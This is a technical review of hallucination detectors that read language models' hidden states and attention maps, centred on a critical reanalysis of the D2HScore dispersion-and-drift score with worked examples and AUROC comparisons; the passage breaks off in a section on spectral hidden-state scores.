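# Dispersion, drift and flat attention spectra as signs of hallucination in language models

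## What these detectors read inside a language model

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it computes each token through a long series of intermediate results. Several hallucination detectors use these results without checking the text against a reference. They rely on reports that the results tend to look different when the model produces false or unsupported content.

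Ding, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report in *D2HScore* that hallucinated answers have low dispersion, meaning that the vectors representing the answer's tokens lie close together, and low drift, meaning that those vectors change little from one layer of the model to the next. *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild* (2026) studies attention, the weights with which each token draws on earlier ones, in models that call software tools. It finds that hallucination appears to make the attention spectrum flatter and raise its entropy. The energy spreads over many components, whereas in valid output it is concentrated in a few.

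The findings are mixed. Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, describe a hidden-state score on which hallucinations take up a larger volume, which is hard to reconcile with their vectors being closer together. *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* (2026) finds more diffuse attention in the hallucinated responses of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B but not in those of Phi-4 or Qwen3-32B. Terminology also varies between papers. *Attention Dispersion as a Diagnostic Signal for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) uses "dispersion" for a property of attention weights. Here, unless otherwise qualified, "dispersion" means the spread of a response's vectors within one layer, and "drift" means change from layer to layer.

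### What counts as a hallucination

The word "hallucination" covers several kinds of failure. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, include content that is factually wrong, such as a wrong birthplace, contradicts itself, or is fabricated without reliable grounding. Unfaithfulness to a source is a different failure. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a summary that says the US drug regulator rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the article being summarized says the regulator approved it in 2019. An answer can be unfaithful even if it is true. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the supplied text dates Google's founding to 2001 and the model answers 1998, which is correct but contradicts the text. The word also covers reasoning errors, where the model has every fact it needs but gets the arithmetic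 wrong.

Detector studies often give all of this a single label. Ding and colleagues mark a response as correct if it exactly matches the reference answer and as hallucinated otherwise. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this rule counts every miscalculation and every "I don't know" as a hallucination.

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% define it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors it surveyed, 23 thought hallucination should be kept separate from expressed uncertainty, but only 4 had done so in their own work. When it re-evaluated 14 existing detection methods, they flagged responses that expressed uncertainty more often than they flagged confident errors. A detector can therefore score well by finding answers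 that already tell the reader they may be wrong.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, distinguish two kinds of confident error. In an associated hallucination, a model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because Obama and Chicago occur together so often in its training text. The same association produces the correct answer to where Obama studied. In an unassociated hallucination, the model has no such association, as with an obscure person, and produces some plausible city. To separate the two, the researchers blocked attention from the tokens naming the subject and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. A large change meant that the answer had depended on the subject. Inside Llama 3 8B, associated hallucinations looked much like correct recall, while unassociated ones were distinct from both.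 On this evidence, the internal signal tracks whether the model is drawing on something it has stored about the subject. It tracks truth only to the extent that answers drawn this way are true and other answers are false.

### Tokens, layers and attention heads

The models in these studies are mostly open ones of the Llama type, whose construction Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, set out step by step. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, and a lookup table turns each token into a vector. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model the vector has 4,096 coordinates. It then passes through 32 layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, followed by a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. Both blocks follow the same rule:

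new vector = old vector + block(rescaled old vector)

The rescaling brings every vector to the same length before it enters the block. Each block's output is added to the vector rather than replacing it, so a large value from one block remains until a later block cancels it. The hidden state of a token at a given layer is its vector after that layer's two additions. The model uses the last hidden state to compute a probability for every possible next token.

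Each attention block runs several heads in parallel, 32 in this model. For every token, a head computes a query and a key. It compares the token's query with the keys of the available tokens and converts the results into positive weights that sum to 1. The head's attention map has one row of these weights for each token. If the third token has the row (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), it takes 70% of its input from the first token, 20% from the second and 10% from itself.

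The causal mask sets each token's attention weight on later tokens to zero, so the attention map is zero above its diagonal and the first token can attend only to itself. A token's hidden state therefore never depends on the tokens after it, which affects how researchers record these signals.

### Eigenvalues and singular values

A "flat" or "steep" spectrum is a list of numbers computed from a matrix, such as its eigenvalues. When multiplying a vector by a square matrix only rescales the vector, the scaling factor is an eigenvalue of the matrix. Suppose two tokens have hidden states of length 1 that point almost the same way, with a dot product of 0.9. The table of all their dot products, called the Gram matrix, has the rows (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1). Multiplying it by the vector (1, 1) gives (1.9, 1.9), so one eigenvalue is 1.9. Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (0.1, −0.1), so the other is 0.1.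 The spectrum is steep because one eigenvalue is much larger than the other. If the two hidden states were at right angles, the matrix would have the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), both eigenvalues would be 1, and the spectrum would be perfectly flat.

Singular values serve the same purpose for any matrix, including a non-square one with a row for each token and 4,096 columns. They are the square roots of the eigenvalues of the matrix multiplied by its transpose. For the two nearly parallel tokens, they are √1.9 ≈ 1.38 and √0.1 ≈ 0.32.

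The choice between singular values and eigenvalues matters little for hidden states, where the eigenvalues are the squares of the singular values, but it matters a good deal for attention maps. *Self-Attention as Transport* (Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura, 2026) uses a two-token matrix with rows (0, 0) and (1, 0), in which the second token attends only to the first. Its singular values are 1 and 0, but its eigenvalues are both 0, because the eigenvalues of a matrix with only zeros above the diagonal are its diagonal entries. A causal attention map has this form, so its eigenvalues show only how much each token attends to itself.

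The example also shows how two claims that seem to conflict could both be true. Tokens that crowd together give a steep hidden-state spectrum, while hallucination is said to flatten the spectrum of a different matrix, the attention matrix. The tight clusters that Ding and colleagues describe are harder to reconcile with the large volumes that Yeats and colleagues describe, since both concern hidden states.

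### Scores, probes and AUROC

A detector can turn these signals into a verdict with a training-free score or a probe. A training-free score applies a fixed formula. HalluShift, one of the baselines tested in *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026), takes the average hidden state at 60% of the model's depth and again at 85%, and reports one minus the cosine similarity between them. A probe is a small classifier that learns from labelled examples which patterns in the hidden states go with hallucination. SAPLMA, another method compared in *PARALLAX*, fits a logistic regression to the last-layer hidden state of the final token. Probes can pick up patterns that nobody thought to write into a formula, but they need labels and also learn patterns specific to their training dataset. The probes in *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs* (Preiß, 2025) beat earlier ones on average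 but still transferred poorly to benchmarks they were not trained on.

Studies grade both kinds of detector by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the detector ranks a randomly chosen hallucinated response as more suspect than a randomly chosen correct one. Suppose five responses have these invented dispersion scores, and the detector treats low dispersion as suspect:

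| Response | Label | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|
| A | hallucinated | 4.1 |
| B | correct | 5.2 |
| C | hallucinated | 5.6 |
| D | correct | 6.3 |
| E | correct | 7.0 |

Two hallucinated and three correct responses make six pairs. Response A scores below all three correct ones, and C scores below D and E but not below B. The detector therefore orders five of the six pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.83. A tie would count as half. If the detector had treated high dispersion as suspect instead, the same data would have given 0.17. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, while a value well below 0.5 means that the score does separate the two groups, but in the opposite direction from the one assumed. This happens in practice. Across three subject areas, the hidden-state score that Yeats and colleagues tested reached 0.94 on irrelevant answers and 0.03 on incoherent ones.

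AUROC depends only on how a detector ranks answers, so it can be used across datasets with different shares of hallucinations. Hussain and Kantarcioglu chose it as their primary metric for this reason. However, a high AUROC doesn't provide the threshold a user needs to block bad answers.

AUROC also does not show which errors the detector catches. For Llama 3 8B, Cheang and colleagues report values of about 0.86 to 0.93 on unassociated hallucinations and 0.48 to 0.69 on associated ones. Their data contained 7,381 unassociated hallucinations and 1,406 associated ones. A detector scoring 0.90 on the first group and 0.60 on the second would score 0.84 × 0.90 + 0.16 × 0.60 ≈ 0.85 overall, and that single figure would not show its weakness on associated hallucinations. Among the subjects with the most Wikipedia readers, associated errors made up 29% of all errors, so the same two scores would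 give an overall figure of 0.81.

### Recording the signals

The basic step is a forward pass, in which the researcher runs the prompt and the response through the model and saves the hidden states, the attention maps or both. This involves several choices, and two studies that make them differently may measure different things under the same name.

The detectors differ in which tokens they use. Ding and colleagues compute dispersion over the response tokens alone, and Hussain and Kantarcioglu also use only those tokens for their averaged hidden states. Yeats and colleagues record every token of the prompt and the response. The causal mask makes the prompt's hidden states identical whichever response follows, so including them cannot help distinguish two answers to the same question. Including them also lets the question's length and subject affect the score.

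Detectors also differ in which layers they read. Ding and colleagues average over all of them. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used four, at 60, 70, 80 and 85% of the model's depth, which they chose before seeing any results. *D-Score* (2026), which presents a score based on the singular values of hidden states, gives results for the best-performing layer of each model. Finding that layer takes labelled data, so labels can raise the AUROC even of a formula without trained parameters. The best layer also varies by subject, so a layer picked on one may work poorly on another. Yeats and colleagues found it at index 30 or 31, the very end of Llama 3.1 8B, for errors in multiplication, and mostly around 14 to 16 for errors about historical dates and word counts.

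A score can also use raw vectors or vectors rescaled to a common length. Ding and colleagues measure Euclidean distance between raw hidden states, so a token whose vector grows longer adds to drift even if its direction stays the same. The cosine in HalluShift ignores length. The next block of the model receives only the rescaled vector, which is a reason to compare only directions. But the longer the raw vector, the less a later addition can change its direction, so length matters too.

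The last choice is where the response comes from. In live generation, the model generates the answer and the researcher labels it afterwards. Ding and colleagues work this way, selecting the model's most probable token at every step, up to 1,024 tokens. In forced scoring, the researcher feeds the model a ready-made response and records what happens inside the model. Dahlem and colleagues attach the benchmark's own factual or hallucinated response to each prompt and run the two through the model in one pass. They note that because their models generate no text, the results apply to how a model processes labelled responses, not to what happens during generation.

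Yeats and colleagues are less concerned, arguing that a model has no awareness that the text is not its own, so the hidden states are a reasonable surrogate for those from free generation. They are right about the mechanics, since a forward pass over the same tokens yields the same hidden states, apart from rounding, whether the model or someone else chose the tokens. But a benchmark's false answer may contain words that this particular model would hardly ever have picked, and the hidden states may reflect that improbability instead of the falsehood. Forced scoring does offer more control. Yeats and colleagues could change one number in an otherwise identical sentence, which free generation does not allow.

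The term "teacher forcing" has at least three uses. It originally meant a training procedure in which the model sees the true preceding text at every position. Yeats and colleagues use it for what this report calls forced scoring. Hussain and Kantarcioglu use "teacher-forced" for benchmarks whose prompt already contains both the correct and the hallucinated answer, which lets a detector succeed by comparing wording. "Answer-in-prompt benchmark" is a clearer name for these. The same dataset can appear with or without this design, so its name is not enough to identify which one a study used. HaluEval, a widely used question-answering set, is an answer-in-prompt benchmark in Hussain and Kantarcioglu's study, but Dahlem and colleagues attach a single response to each of its prompts.

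### Massive activations

Euclidean distance weights all 4,096 coordinates equally, although their magnitudes differ greatly. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a handful of values in the hidden states are thousands of times larger than the rest. They loosely define a value as massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median of the hidden states at that layer. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest value was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. Of the roughly 40,000 values they recorded at one layer for a short sentence, at most four were massive.

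A single very large coordinate can dominate the distance between two tokens. Suppose two tokens differ by 0.4 in each of 4,095 ordinary coordinates. The squared differences add up to 4,095 × 0.16 ≈ 655, so the distance is about 26. If the remaining coordinate is 2,622 in one token and close to zero in the other, it adds about 6.9 million to the sum, and the distance rises to about 2,622. The other 4,095 coordinates, where any difference in meaning would have to appear, then contribute about 0.01% of the squared distance.

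The large values carry almost no information about the particular text, but the model needs them. When the 2024 team set them to zero at the layer where they first appear, LLaMA2-7B's average accuracy on five standard tests fell from 69% to 37%. When the team replaced them with their average over many texts, accuracy did not change. These nearly constant values are a problem for a detector because they dominate the distance without helping to separate true from false. They also vary slightly between texts. Across 100 texts, the largest value averaged 2,557, and its standard deviation of 141 was about five times the entire ordinary distance of 26 in the example.

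How much massive activations distort a score depends on where they occur. In LLaMA2-13B they occur only at the first token of the sequence, which belongs to the prompt, so a score that uses only response tokens avoids them. In LLaMA2-7B they also occur at the first full stop or line break. In Mistral-7B they also occur at other punctuation and at words such as "and" or "of", some of which may be in the response. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reports that they rise in the early layers, stay high through a long plateau and fall abruptly near the end. In Qwen3 8B the plateau runs from layer 7 to about layer 35 of 36, so an average over all layers mostly covers layers that contain massive activations. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, report that a single input coordinate, at a fixed position in each model, controls whether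 a token develops them.

Switching from Euclidean distance to cosine only partly solves the problem. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that between one and five coordinates often dominate both measures in the language models it tested. Rescaling vectors to length 1 does limit the distortion, because two such vectors can never be more than 2 apart. A more direct remedy is to leave out the affected tokens or coordinates and check whether the score still separates the two groups.

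Massive activations also affect attention maps. In LLaMA2-7B, from layer 3 onwards, most attention goes to the two tokens that carry these activations, regardless of what the tokens mean. Any measure of how concentrated or diffuse attention is will therefore partly reflect how much attention these two tokens receive.

### Storage and access

Hidden states and attention maps differ greatly in bulk. Take the 8-billion-parameter model with 32 layers, 32 heads per layer and a width of 4,096, and a text of 1,000 tokens. The hidden states come to

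32 layers × 1,000 tokens × 4,096 coordinates ≈ 131 million values,

and the attention maps to

32 layers × 32 heads × 1,000 × 1,000 ≈ 1.02 billion weights.

At two bytes per number, the hidden states for a single response take up about 260 megabytes and the attention maps about 2 gigabytes. The causal mask makes nearly half of the attention weights zero, so leaving them out can nearly halve the storage for the maps. The gap still widens with length, because hidden states grow in proportion to the number of tokens and attention maps grow with its square. At 10,000 tokens, the hidden states contain 1.3 billion numbers and the attention maps 102 billion. Few detectors need to keep all of them. The attention score that Yeats and colleagues tested uses only the diagonal of each map, about one million numbers for the 1,000-token text, and a program can compute such a summary layer by layer and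 discard the rest.

All of this requires access to the model's weights, or at least to its activations while it runs. Someone who can use a closed commercial model only through its text interface cannot record its hidden states or attention maps. *Sample Transform Cost-Based Training-Free Hallucination Detector for Large Language Models* (2026) works around this by sampling several answers from the closed model and putting them through an open one by forced scoring. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) likewise trains probes on one model's hidden states to judge text that another model wrote. In both cases the signal comes from the observing model, so it may still help to find errors, but it is not evidence about the state of the model that made them.

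## Computing the dispersion and drift score

Ding and colleagues combine dispersion and drift into a training-free score called D2HScore (Dispersion and Drift-based Hallucination Score). They compute it from the hidden states and attention maps of one response, and a low value indicates hallucination.

### The formulas

Suppose a response has T tokens and the model has L layers, and write h(l, t) for the hidden state of token t at layer l. The centre of the response at layer l is the average of its hidden states:

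c(l) = [h(l, 1) + … + h(l, T)] / T

The dispersion of that layer is the average Euclidean distance between the tokens and the centre. Averaging over all layers gives the dispersion of the response:

D(l) = [‖h(l, 1) − c(l)‖ + … + ‖h(l, T) − c(l)‖] / T

dispersion = [D(1) + … + D(L)] / L

Drift uses only the tokens that receive the most attention. At each layer, Ding and colleagues average the attention maps of all heads, take the row belonging to the final response token, and keep a fixed share of the tokens with the largest weights in that row. They call these the key tokens. If m(l) is the average hidden state of the key tokens at layer l, then

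drift = [‖m(2) − m(1)‖ + … + ‖m(L) − m(L−1)‖] / (L − 1)

Selecting tokens in this way is the main difference from Chain-of-Embedding, an earlier method that follows the average of all response tokens through the layers. The last step rescales dispersion and drift to run from 0 to 1 and gives them equal weight:

D2HScore = 0.5 × normalised dispersion + 0.5 × normalised drift

Because both parts use raw vectors, layers with long vectors count for more in the averages than layers with short ones.

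### A worked example

Take an invented response of three tokens in a model with two layers and only two coordinates per hidden state:

| Token | Hidden state at layer 1 | Hidden state at layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | (3, 4) |
| 2 | (3, 0) | (0, 4) |
| 3 | (6, 0) | (15, 4) |

At layer 1 the centre is (3, 0) and the three tokens lie 3, 0 and 3 away from it, an average of 2. At layer 2 the centre is (6, 4) and the distances are 3, 6 and 9, an average of 6. The dispersion of the response is (2 + 6) / 2 = 4.

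In the drift example, the averaged attention map is the same at both layers, with rows (1, 0, 0), (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.1, 0.5, 0.4). The score keeps the two tokens with the most weight in the final row, which are tokens 2 and 3. The average of their vectors moves from (4.5, 0) at layer 1 to (7.5, 4) at layer 2, a step of (3, 4), so the drift is 5.

The pseudocode in the paper's appendix gives a different answer because it ranks tokens by the attention they receive from all response tokens, not just the final one, averaged over the rows of the map. Token 1 then scores (1 + 0.6 + 0.1) / 3 ≈ 0.57, token 2 scores 0.30 and token 3 scores 0.13, so the key tokens are 1 and 2. Their average moves from (1.5, 0) to (1.5, 4), so the drift is 4.

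In a long response, the two rules could select very different tokens. Because of the causal mask, every later token can attend to the first token of the response, but only the last token can attend to the last token. Averaging over rows therefore favours the beginning of the response, while the final token's row has no such built-in bias. Ding and colleagues do not say which rule produced their results.

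Under either rule, the key tokens may change from one layer to the next, and drift then includes the effect of switching tokens. Suppose the hidden states of all three tokens stayed at their layer 1 positions, but the key tokens changed from tokens 2 and 3 to tokens 1 and 2. The average would shift from (4.5, 0) to (1.5, 0), giving a drift of 3. A high drift score can therefore mean that the model changed the representations of the key tokens or that attention moved to other tokens.

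Normalisation requires other responses for comparison. If dispersion ranges from 2 to 10 across a collection of responses and drift ranges from 3 to 7, this response has a normalised dispersion of (4 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 0.25 and a normalised drift of (5 − 3) / (7 − 3) = 0.5. Its D2HScore is 0.375. With the key tokens from the pseudocode, the score would be 0.25, and the lower score would make the response more suspect.

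### Breadth and depth of meaning

In Ding and colleagues' explanation of the score, each token of a faithful response adds new meaning, so the hidden states spread out, which they call semantic breadth. The model also refines the central concepts from layer to layer, so the hidden states of the key tokens keep changing, which they call semantic depth. They propose that hallucination occurs when a response lacks breadth, depth or both.

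The first illustration is a plot of the token vectors of correct and hallucinated GSM8K answers at layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, reduced to two dimensions. The vectors of correct answers look widely spread, while those of hallucinated answers form tight clusters.

The experiments test whether low scores go with wrong answers, but not the explanation for this, since none of them measures how varied the content of a response is or whether movement between layers amounts to refining a concept. Euclidean distance also depends on features other than meaning, including the length of the vectors and perhaps the mix of words, digits and line breaks. The number of tokens also affects dispersion through simple arithmetic.

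One of the hallucinated answers in the appendix fits the explanation poorly. In the problem, a man buys a house for $80,000, spends $50,000 on repairs and raises its value by 150%. The model takes twelve steps, introduces an unknown x, sets up an equation, and arrives at a profit of $20,000 instead of the correct $70,000. A correct answer in the appendix, to a problem about a woman who sells duck eggs, takes only three steps. The wrong answer is confused, but it isn't obviously narrower in content. A better test of the explanation would compare responses that are identical except for one wrong number, the kind of edit Yeats and colleagues made when studying other scores.

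### The experiments

Ding and colleagues tested five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Llama2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen1.5-7B are ordinary chat models. DeepSeek trained the other two, DS-Llama-8B and DS-Qwen-7B, on the output of its larger reasoning model R1, and they tend to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

The questions came from five datasets:

- GSM8K, with 1,318 school mathematics problems
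- TheoremQA, with 800 university-level questions that require a theorem from mathematics, physics, engineering or finance
- MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, from which they drew 20 questions per subject
- Belebele, a reading-comprehension test, of which they used the 900 English questions
- MGSM, a translation of GSM8K problems, with 250 per language, for which they report French and Japanese

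For most datasets, the models were prompted to reason step by step and put their result on a last line beginning with "Answer:". Each model generated its own responses of up to 1,024 tokens by greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step. The labels came from exact matching against the reference answers.

The study compares D2HScore with seven other training-free scores. Five use only the model's output probabilities or the logits behind them: average maximum probability, perplexity, entropy, maximum probability after temperature scaling, and energy. The other two, CoE-R and CoE-C, come from Chain-of-Embedding. The study defines perplexity as the average negative logarithm of the highest probability at each step. Under greedy decoding, the model always picks the most probable token, so this definition ranks responses exactly as ordinary perplexity would.

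All seven need just one response, so the comparison is fair in terms of computation. But it includes no trained probe and no method that samples several answers and checks whether they agree. It therefore shows how D2HScore compares with other scores that need little computation, but not with the best available detectors.

### Results for each signal

On GSM8K with Llama-3.1-8B, dispersion alone reached an AUROC of 0.74 and drift alone 0.76. Ding and colleagues say hallucinated responses score "consistently" lower, which overstates these results. An AUROC of 0.74 means that the hallucinated response scores higher in about one in four pairings with a correct response.

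An ablation that scores each component separately gives the following AUROC values. The paper doesn't name the dataset, but the combined figures are identical to those for Belebele.

| Model | Dispersion | Drift | D2HScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 0.643 | 0.716 | 0.722 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 0.583 | 0.598 | 0.613 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.766 | 0.793 | 0.810 |
| DS-Llama-8B | 0.961 | 0.948 | 0.985 |

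Combining dispersion and drift improved on the better of the two by between 0.006 and 0.024. The gain is consistent but small, which suggests that the two signals mostly flag the same responses, perhaps partly because both depend on vector length. On Llama2-7B, drift alone performs almost as well as the combination, so there is little evidence that both signals are needed there.

The gain also depends on the metric. For Qwen1.5-7B, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) is lower for the full score (0.821) than for drift (0.834) or dispersion (0.842). This contradicts Ding and colleagues' statement that the full score always has the better AUROC and AUPR.

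A separate test directly supports using attention to select tokens, though it covers only one model, Qwen1.5-7B, and one dataset, TheoremQA. Ding and colleagues varied the share of tokens kept from 10% to 100% and compared the most-attended tokens with a random selection of the same size. The most-attended tokens worked better throughout. They performed best at 40% or 50%, where they did better than using every token, and were weaker at 10%.

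### Results for the combined score

Each cell below gives the AUROC of D2HScore, then the best AUROC among the seven baselines for the same model and dataset. A dash means the paper reports no result.

| Dataset | Llama2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen1.5-7B | DS-Llama-8B | DS-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.622 / 0.614 | – | 0.745 / 0.737 | 0.653 / 0.652 | 0.742 / 0.677 |
| TheoremQA | 0.632 / 0.614 | – | 0.759 / 0.714 | 0.668 / 0.596 | 0.764 / 0.518 |
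| MMLU | 0.602 / 0.624 | 0.697 / 0.700 | 0.652 / 0.646 | 0.931 / 0.927 | – |
| Belebele | 0.722 / 0.601 | 0.810 / 0.779 | 0.613 / 0.551 | 0.985 / 0.947 | – |
| MGSM, French | 0.714 / 0.658 | – | – | 0.615 / 0.576 | – |
| MGSM, Japanese | 0.608 / 0.574 | – | – | 0.711 / 0.667 | – |

D2HScore wins 18 of the 20 comparisons. The margin ranges from 0.001 for DS-Llama-8B on GSM8K to 0.247 for DS-Qwen-7B on TheoremQA, with a median of about 0.036. Both losses are on MMLU, to CoE-R for Llama2-7B and to energy for Llama-3.1-8B.

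The comparison is demanding in one respect, because the best baseline varies from cell to cell and can't be known in advance. CoE-R reaches 0.774 for Llama-3.1-8B on Belebele but only 0.431 for Qwen1.5-7B on GSM8K, where it tends to rank hallucinated and correct answers in the wrong order. D2HScore never falls below 0.60, and low values indicate hallucination in all 20 cases. This consistency supports the score more strongly than most of the individual margins do.

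Several of those margins are too small to mean much. In six of the 20 comparisons the two scores are less than 0.01 apart, and the tables give no confidence intervals. The sample sizes can be inferred from another metric in the paper, the false positive rate at 95% recall. Here it is the share of hallucinated answers that would pass if the threshold were loose enough to keep 95% of the correct ones, so each rate is a whole number divided by the number of hallucinated answers. The rates for Llama2-7B on GSM8K all fit a total of 980 hallucinated answers, which leaves 338 correct ones. With samples of that size, an AUROC of 0.62 has a standard error of about 0.02, more than twice the lead of 0.622 over 0.614. Scoring the same responses with both methods removes some of the noise, but a difference this small still can't establish which method is better.

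The same calculation gives only 71 hallucinated answers for Llama-3.1-8B on Belebele. The standard error there is between 0.02 and 0.03, so D2HScore's lead of 0.031 could be sampling noise. But its lead of 0.247 for DS-Qwen-7B on TheoremQA, based on 599 hallucinated and about 200 correct answers, is far too large to be sampling noise.

Even that result would have limited use for filtering answers. At the threshold that keeps 95% of the correct answers, D2HScore lets through 83% of the hallucinated ones, compared with 95% for CoE-R. For Llama2-7B on GSM8K, it lets through 91%, about the same as CoE-R. The score does better on Belebele, but it still lets through more than half of Llama-3.1-8B's hallucinated answers.

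### High scores for DS-Llama-8B

The highest AUROC values in the study, 0.931 on MMLU and 0.985 on Belebele, both belong to DS-Llama-8B. This model's errors are unusually easy to detect, and most of that performance is possible without hidden states. Average maximum probability alone reaches 0.884 and 0.925 on the same two datasets, and entropy reaches 0.888 and 0.933. For the three chat models, maximum probability stays between 0.44 and 0.57 on these datasets.

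The 1,024-token limit is a plausible cause. A model that reasons at length may reach the limit before it writes its "Answer:" line, and the exact-match rule then counts the unfinished response as a hallucination. The false positive rates imply that DS-Llama-8B got 697 of 1,140 MMLU questions wrong, whereas Llama-3.1-8B, a chat model of the same size, got 320 wrong. A model trained for reasoning would not normally do so much worse, which suggests that many of its responses were cut off. Ding and colleagues do not report how many responses reached the limit, so this is a conjecture.

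If this explanation is right, the detectors were partly separating finished responses from unfinished ones. That is much easier than finding a false statement in a complete answer, and a program could do it by checking for the answer line. On GSM8K, where the same model got only about 22% of the problems wrong, D2HScore reached 0.653 and entropy 0.652.

### Obstacles to reproducing the score

The disagreement over key tokens is one of several gaps in the published method. Another is how many tokens to keep, which the main text defines as a percentage and the pseudocode as a count. The paper doesn't give the value used in the main experiments. If Ding and colleagues chose 40% or 50% because it worked best on TheoremQA with Qwen1.5-7B, then labelled data influenced at least that result, even though the formula involves no training.

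It is also unclear whether prompt tokens can be key tokens. In an attention map, the final response token attends to both the prompt and the response, but the pseudocode uses a table with one row and one column per response token, which implies that it excludes the prompt. The equation in the main text doesn't resolve this ambiguity. If the first prompt token counted as a key token, its massive activations could dominate the drift.

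Normalisation creates a more serious problem. The pseudocode rescales dispersion and drift to between 0 and 1, but Ding and colleagues do not state which responses set the minimum and maximum. These responses could come from one model on one dataset, from all datasets together, or from a separate reference set. The choice can change how the sum of the two signals ranks responses, and therefore its AUROC. It does not affect the AUROC of either signal alone, because rescaling one signal leaves the order of the responses unchanged.

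In the worked example, dispersion ranged from 2 to 10 and drift from 3 to 7, and a response with a dispersion of 4 and a drift of 5 scored 0.375. A second response with a dispersion of 5 and a drift of 4.6 would score 0.5 × 0.375 + 0.5 × 0.4 ≈ 0.388, so the first response is the more suspect. Adding a single outlier with a dispersion of 18 doubles the dispersion range, which reduces the influence of dispersion on the whole ranking. The first response's score drops to 0.313 and the second's to 0.294, so their order reverses even though neither response has changed.

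This also affects anyone who scores responses as they arrive. A single response has no range, so the user must set the minimum and maximum beforehand from other data.

The reporting also has smaller inconsistencies. The MMLU sample is reported as 1,140 questions in one place and 1,440 in another, while the stated 52 subjects with 20 questions each would make 1,040. MMLU has 57 subjects, so 1,140 is probably right. One example in the appendix pairs a question about the price of pastries with a response about a lemon tree, and another pairs a question about share prices with a response about matrices. These look like copying errors, and they don't show that the labels in the experiments were wrong.

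The comparison with energy on MMLU, which D2HScore narrowly loses by 0.697 to 0.700, may have a more substantial flaw, because the energy and temperature scaling results seem to come from a different set of responses. For Llama-3.1-8B, the false positive rates of D2HScore and five of the baselines are all consistent with a total of 320 hallucinated answers, but the rates for energy (80.97%) and temperature scaling (85.82%) are not. Temperature scaling also beats plain maximum probability by 0.07 in AUROC here, while the two are close in the other results for the main datasets.

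### Independent evidence

Ding and colleagues posted their paper on 15 September 2025, marked as under review. Nobody appears to have independently replicated its results. The models and datasets are public and the original experiments ran on two consumer graphics cards, so the incomplete description of the method is a bigger obstacle to replication than the cost.

Two large 2026 comparisons of hallucination detectors do not include D2HScore. One, by Hussain and Kantarcioglu, covers 22 methods. On its two collections of freely generated answers, every label-free method, including HalluShift, stayed near chance. Trained probes reached 0.91 on one collection, but no method exceeded 0.57 on the other. These results are a reason to be cautious about a new label-free score, but they do not directly test D2HScore, whose evidence comes mainly from step-by-step reasoning and multiple-choice questions.

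The other comparison comes from *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets with Llama-3.1-8B. It helps because the main results table of Ding and colleagues omits that model on GSM8K, and so gives no baseline for their figures of 0.74 and 0.76 for the separate signals. In *OpenHalDet*, perplexity averaged 0.783 over GSM8K and SVAMP, another set of school mathematics problems, and the best trained probe averaged 0.841.

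The two studies differ too much for a direct ranking. Li and colleagues had a language model judge the answers, removed those in which the model declined to answer, and scored a held-out fifth of each dataset. On Belebele they report 0.692 for perplexity with Llama-3.1-8B, while Ding and colleagues report 0.593 on the English part. Because this baseline differs by about 0.10 between the studies, a lead of a few hundredths in one study may not hold in another. Still, given the 0.783, dispersion and drift may offer no advantage on GSM8K over a score that uses only output probabilities.

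The only known independent reuse of the score is for a different problem, separating unusual inputs from normal ones. In *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, Saghir (2026) computed dispersion and drift over the tokens of an input text, not a generated answer, in a small model, Qwen3-0.6B. The adapted score distinguished spam from ordinary text messages with an AUROC of 0.919, but the AUROC fell to 0.530 when Saghir compared only messages of similar length. With the same control for length, the AUROC for detecting jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules, fell from 0.836 to 0.455.

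Matching by length also leaves a smaller and different sample, which may explain some of the drop. But another score in the same study, based on distances between embeddings, fell only from 0.890 to 0.828 on the spam data. The remaining messages were evidently still distinguishable, and the adapted D2HScore had depended mostly on their length. Ding and colleagues did not control for length, so their experiments don't show whether the original score has the same weakness on generated answers.

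## Measuring the spectrum of the hidden states

D2HScore measures dispersion as an average of distances and associates hallucination with less of it. Several other detectors measure spread through the eigenvalues or singular values of a matrix of hidden states, and those with a fixed polarity associate hallucination with more spread. An example with two tokens shows that these associations need not contradict each other.

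### Distance and volume

Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues introduced the oldest of these scores for a single response, the hidden score, in *LLM-Check*, in 2024. It starts from the Gram matrix G of the m tokens' hidden states at one layer. If λ(1), …, λ(m) are the eigenvalues of G, then

hidden score = (1/m) × log det G = [log λ(1) + … + log λ(m)] / m

and a high value indicates hallucination. The determinant of G is a squared volume. For two tokens it is the squared area of the parallelogram with the two vectors as sides. With more tokens, one can build it up in order: take each vector's distance from everything that combinations of the earlier vectors can reach, square these distances and multiply them. A token that nearly repeats earlier ones therefore shrinks the volume, even if its vector is long.

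Matrix entropy uses the same eigenvalues but converts them into shares of their total:

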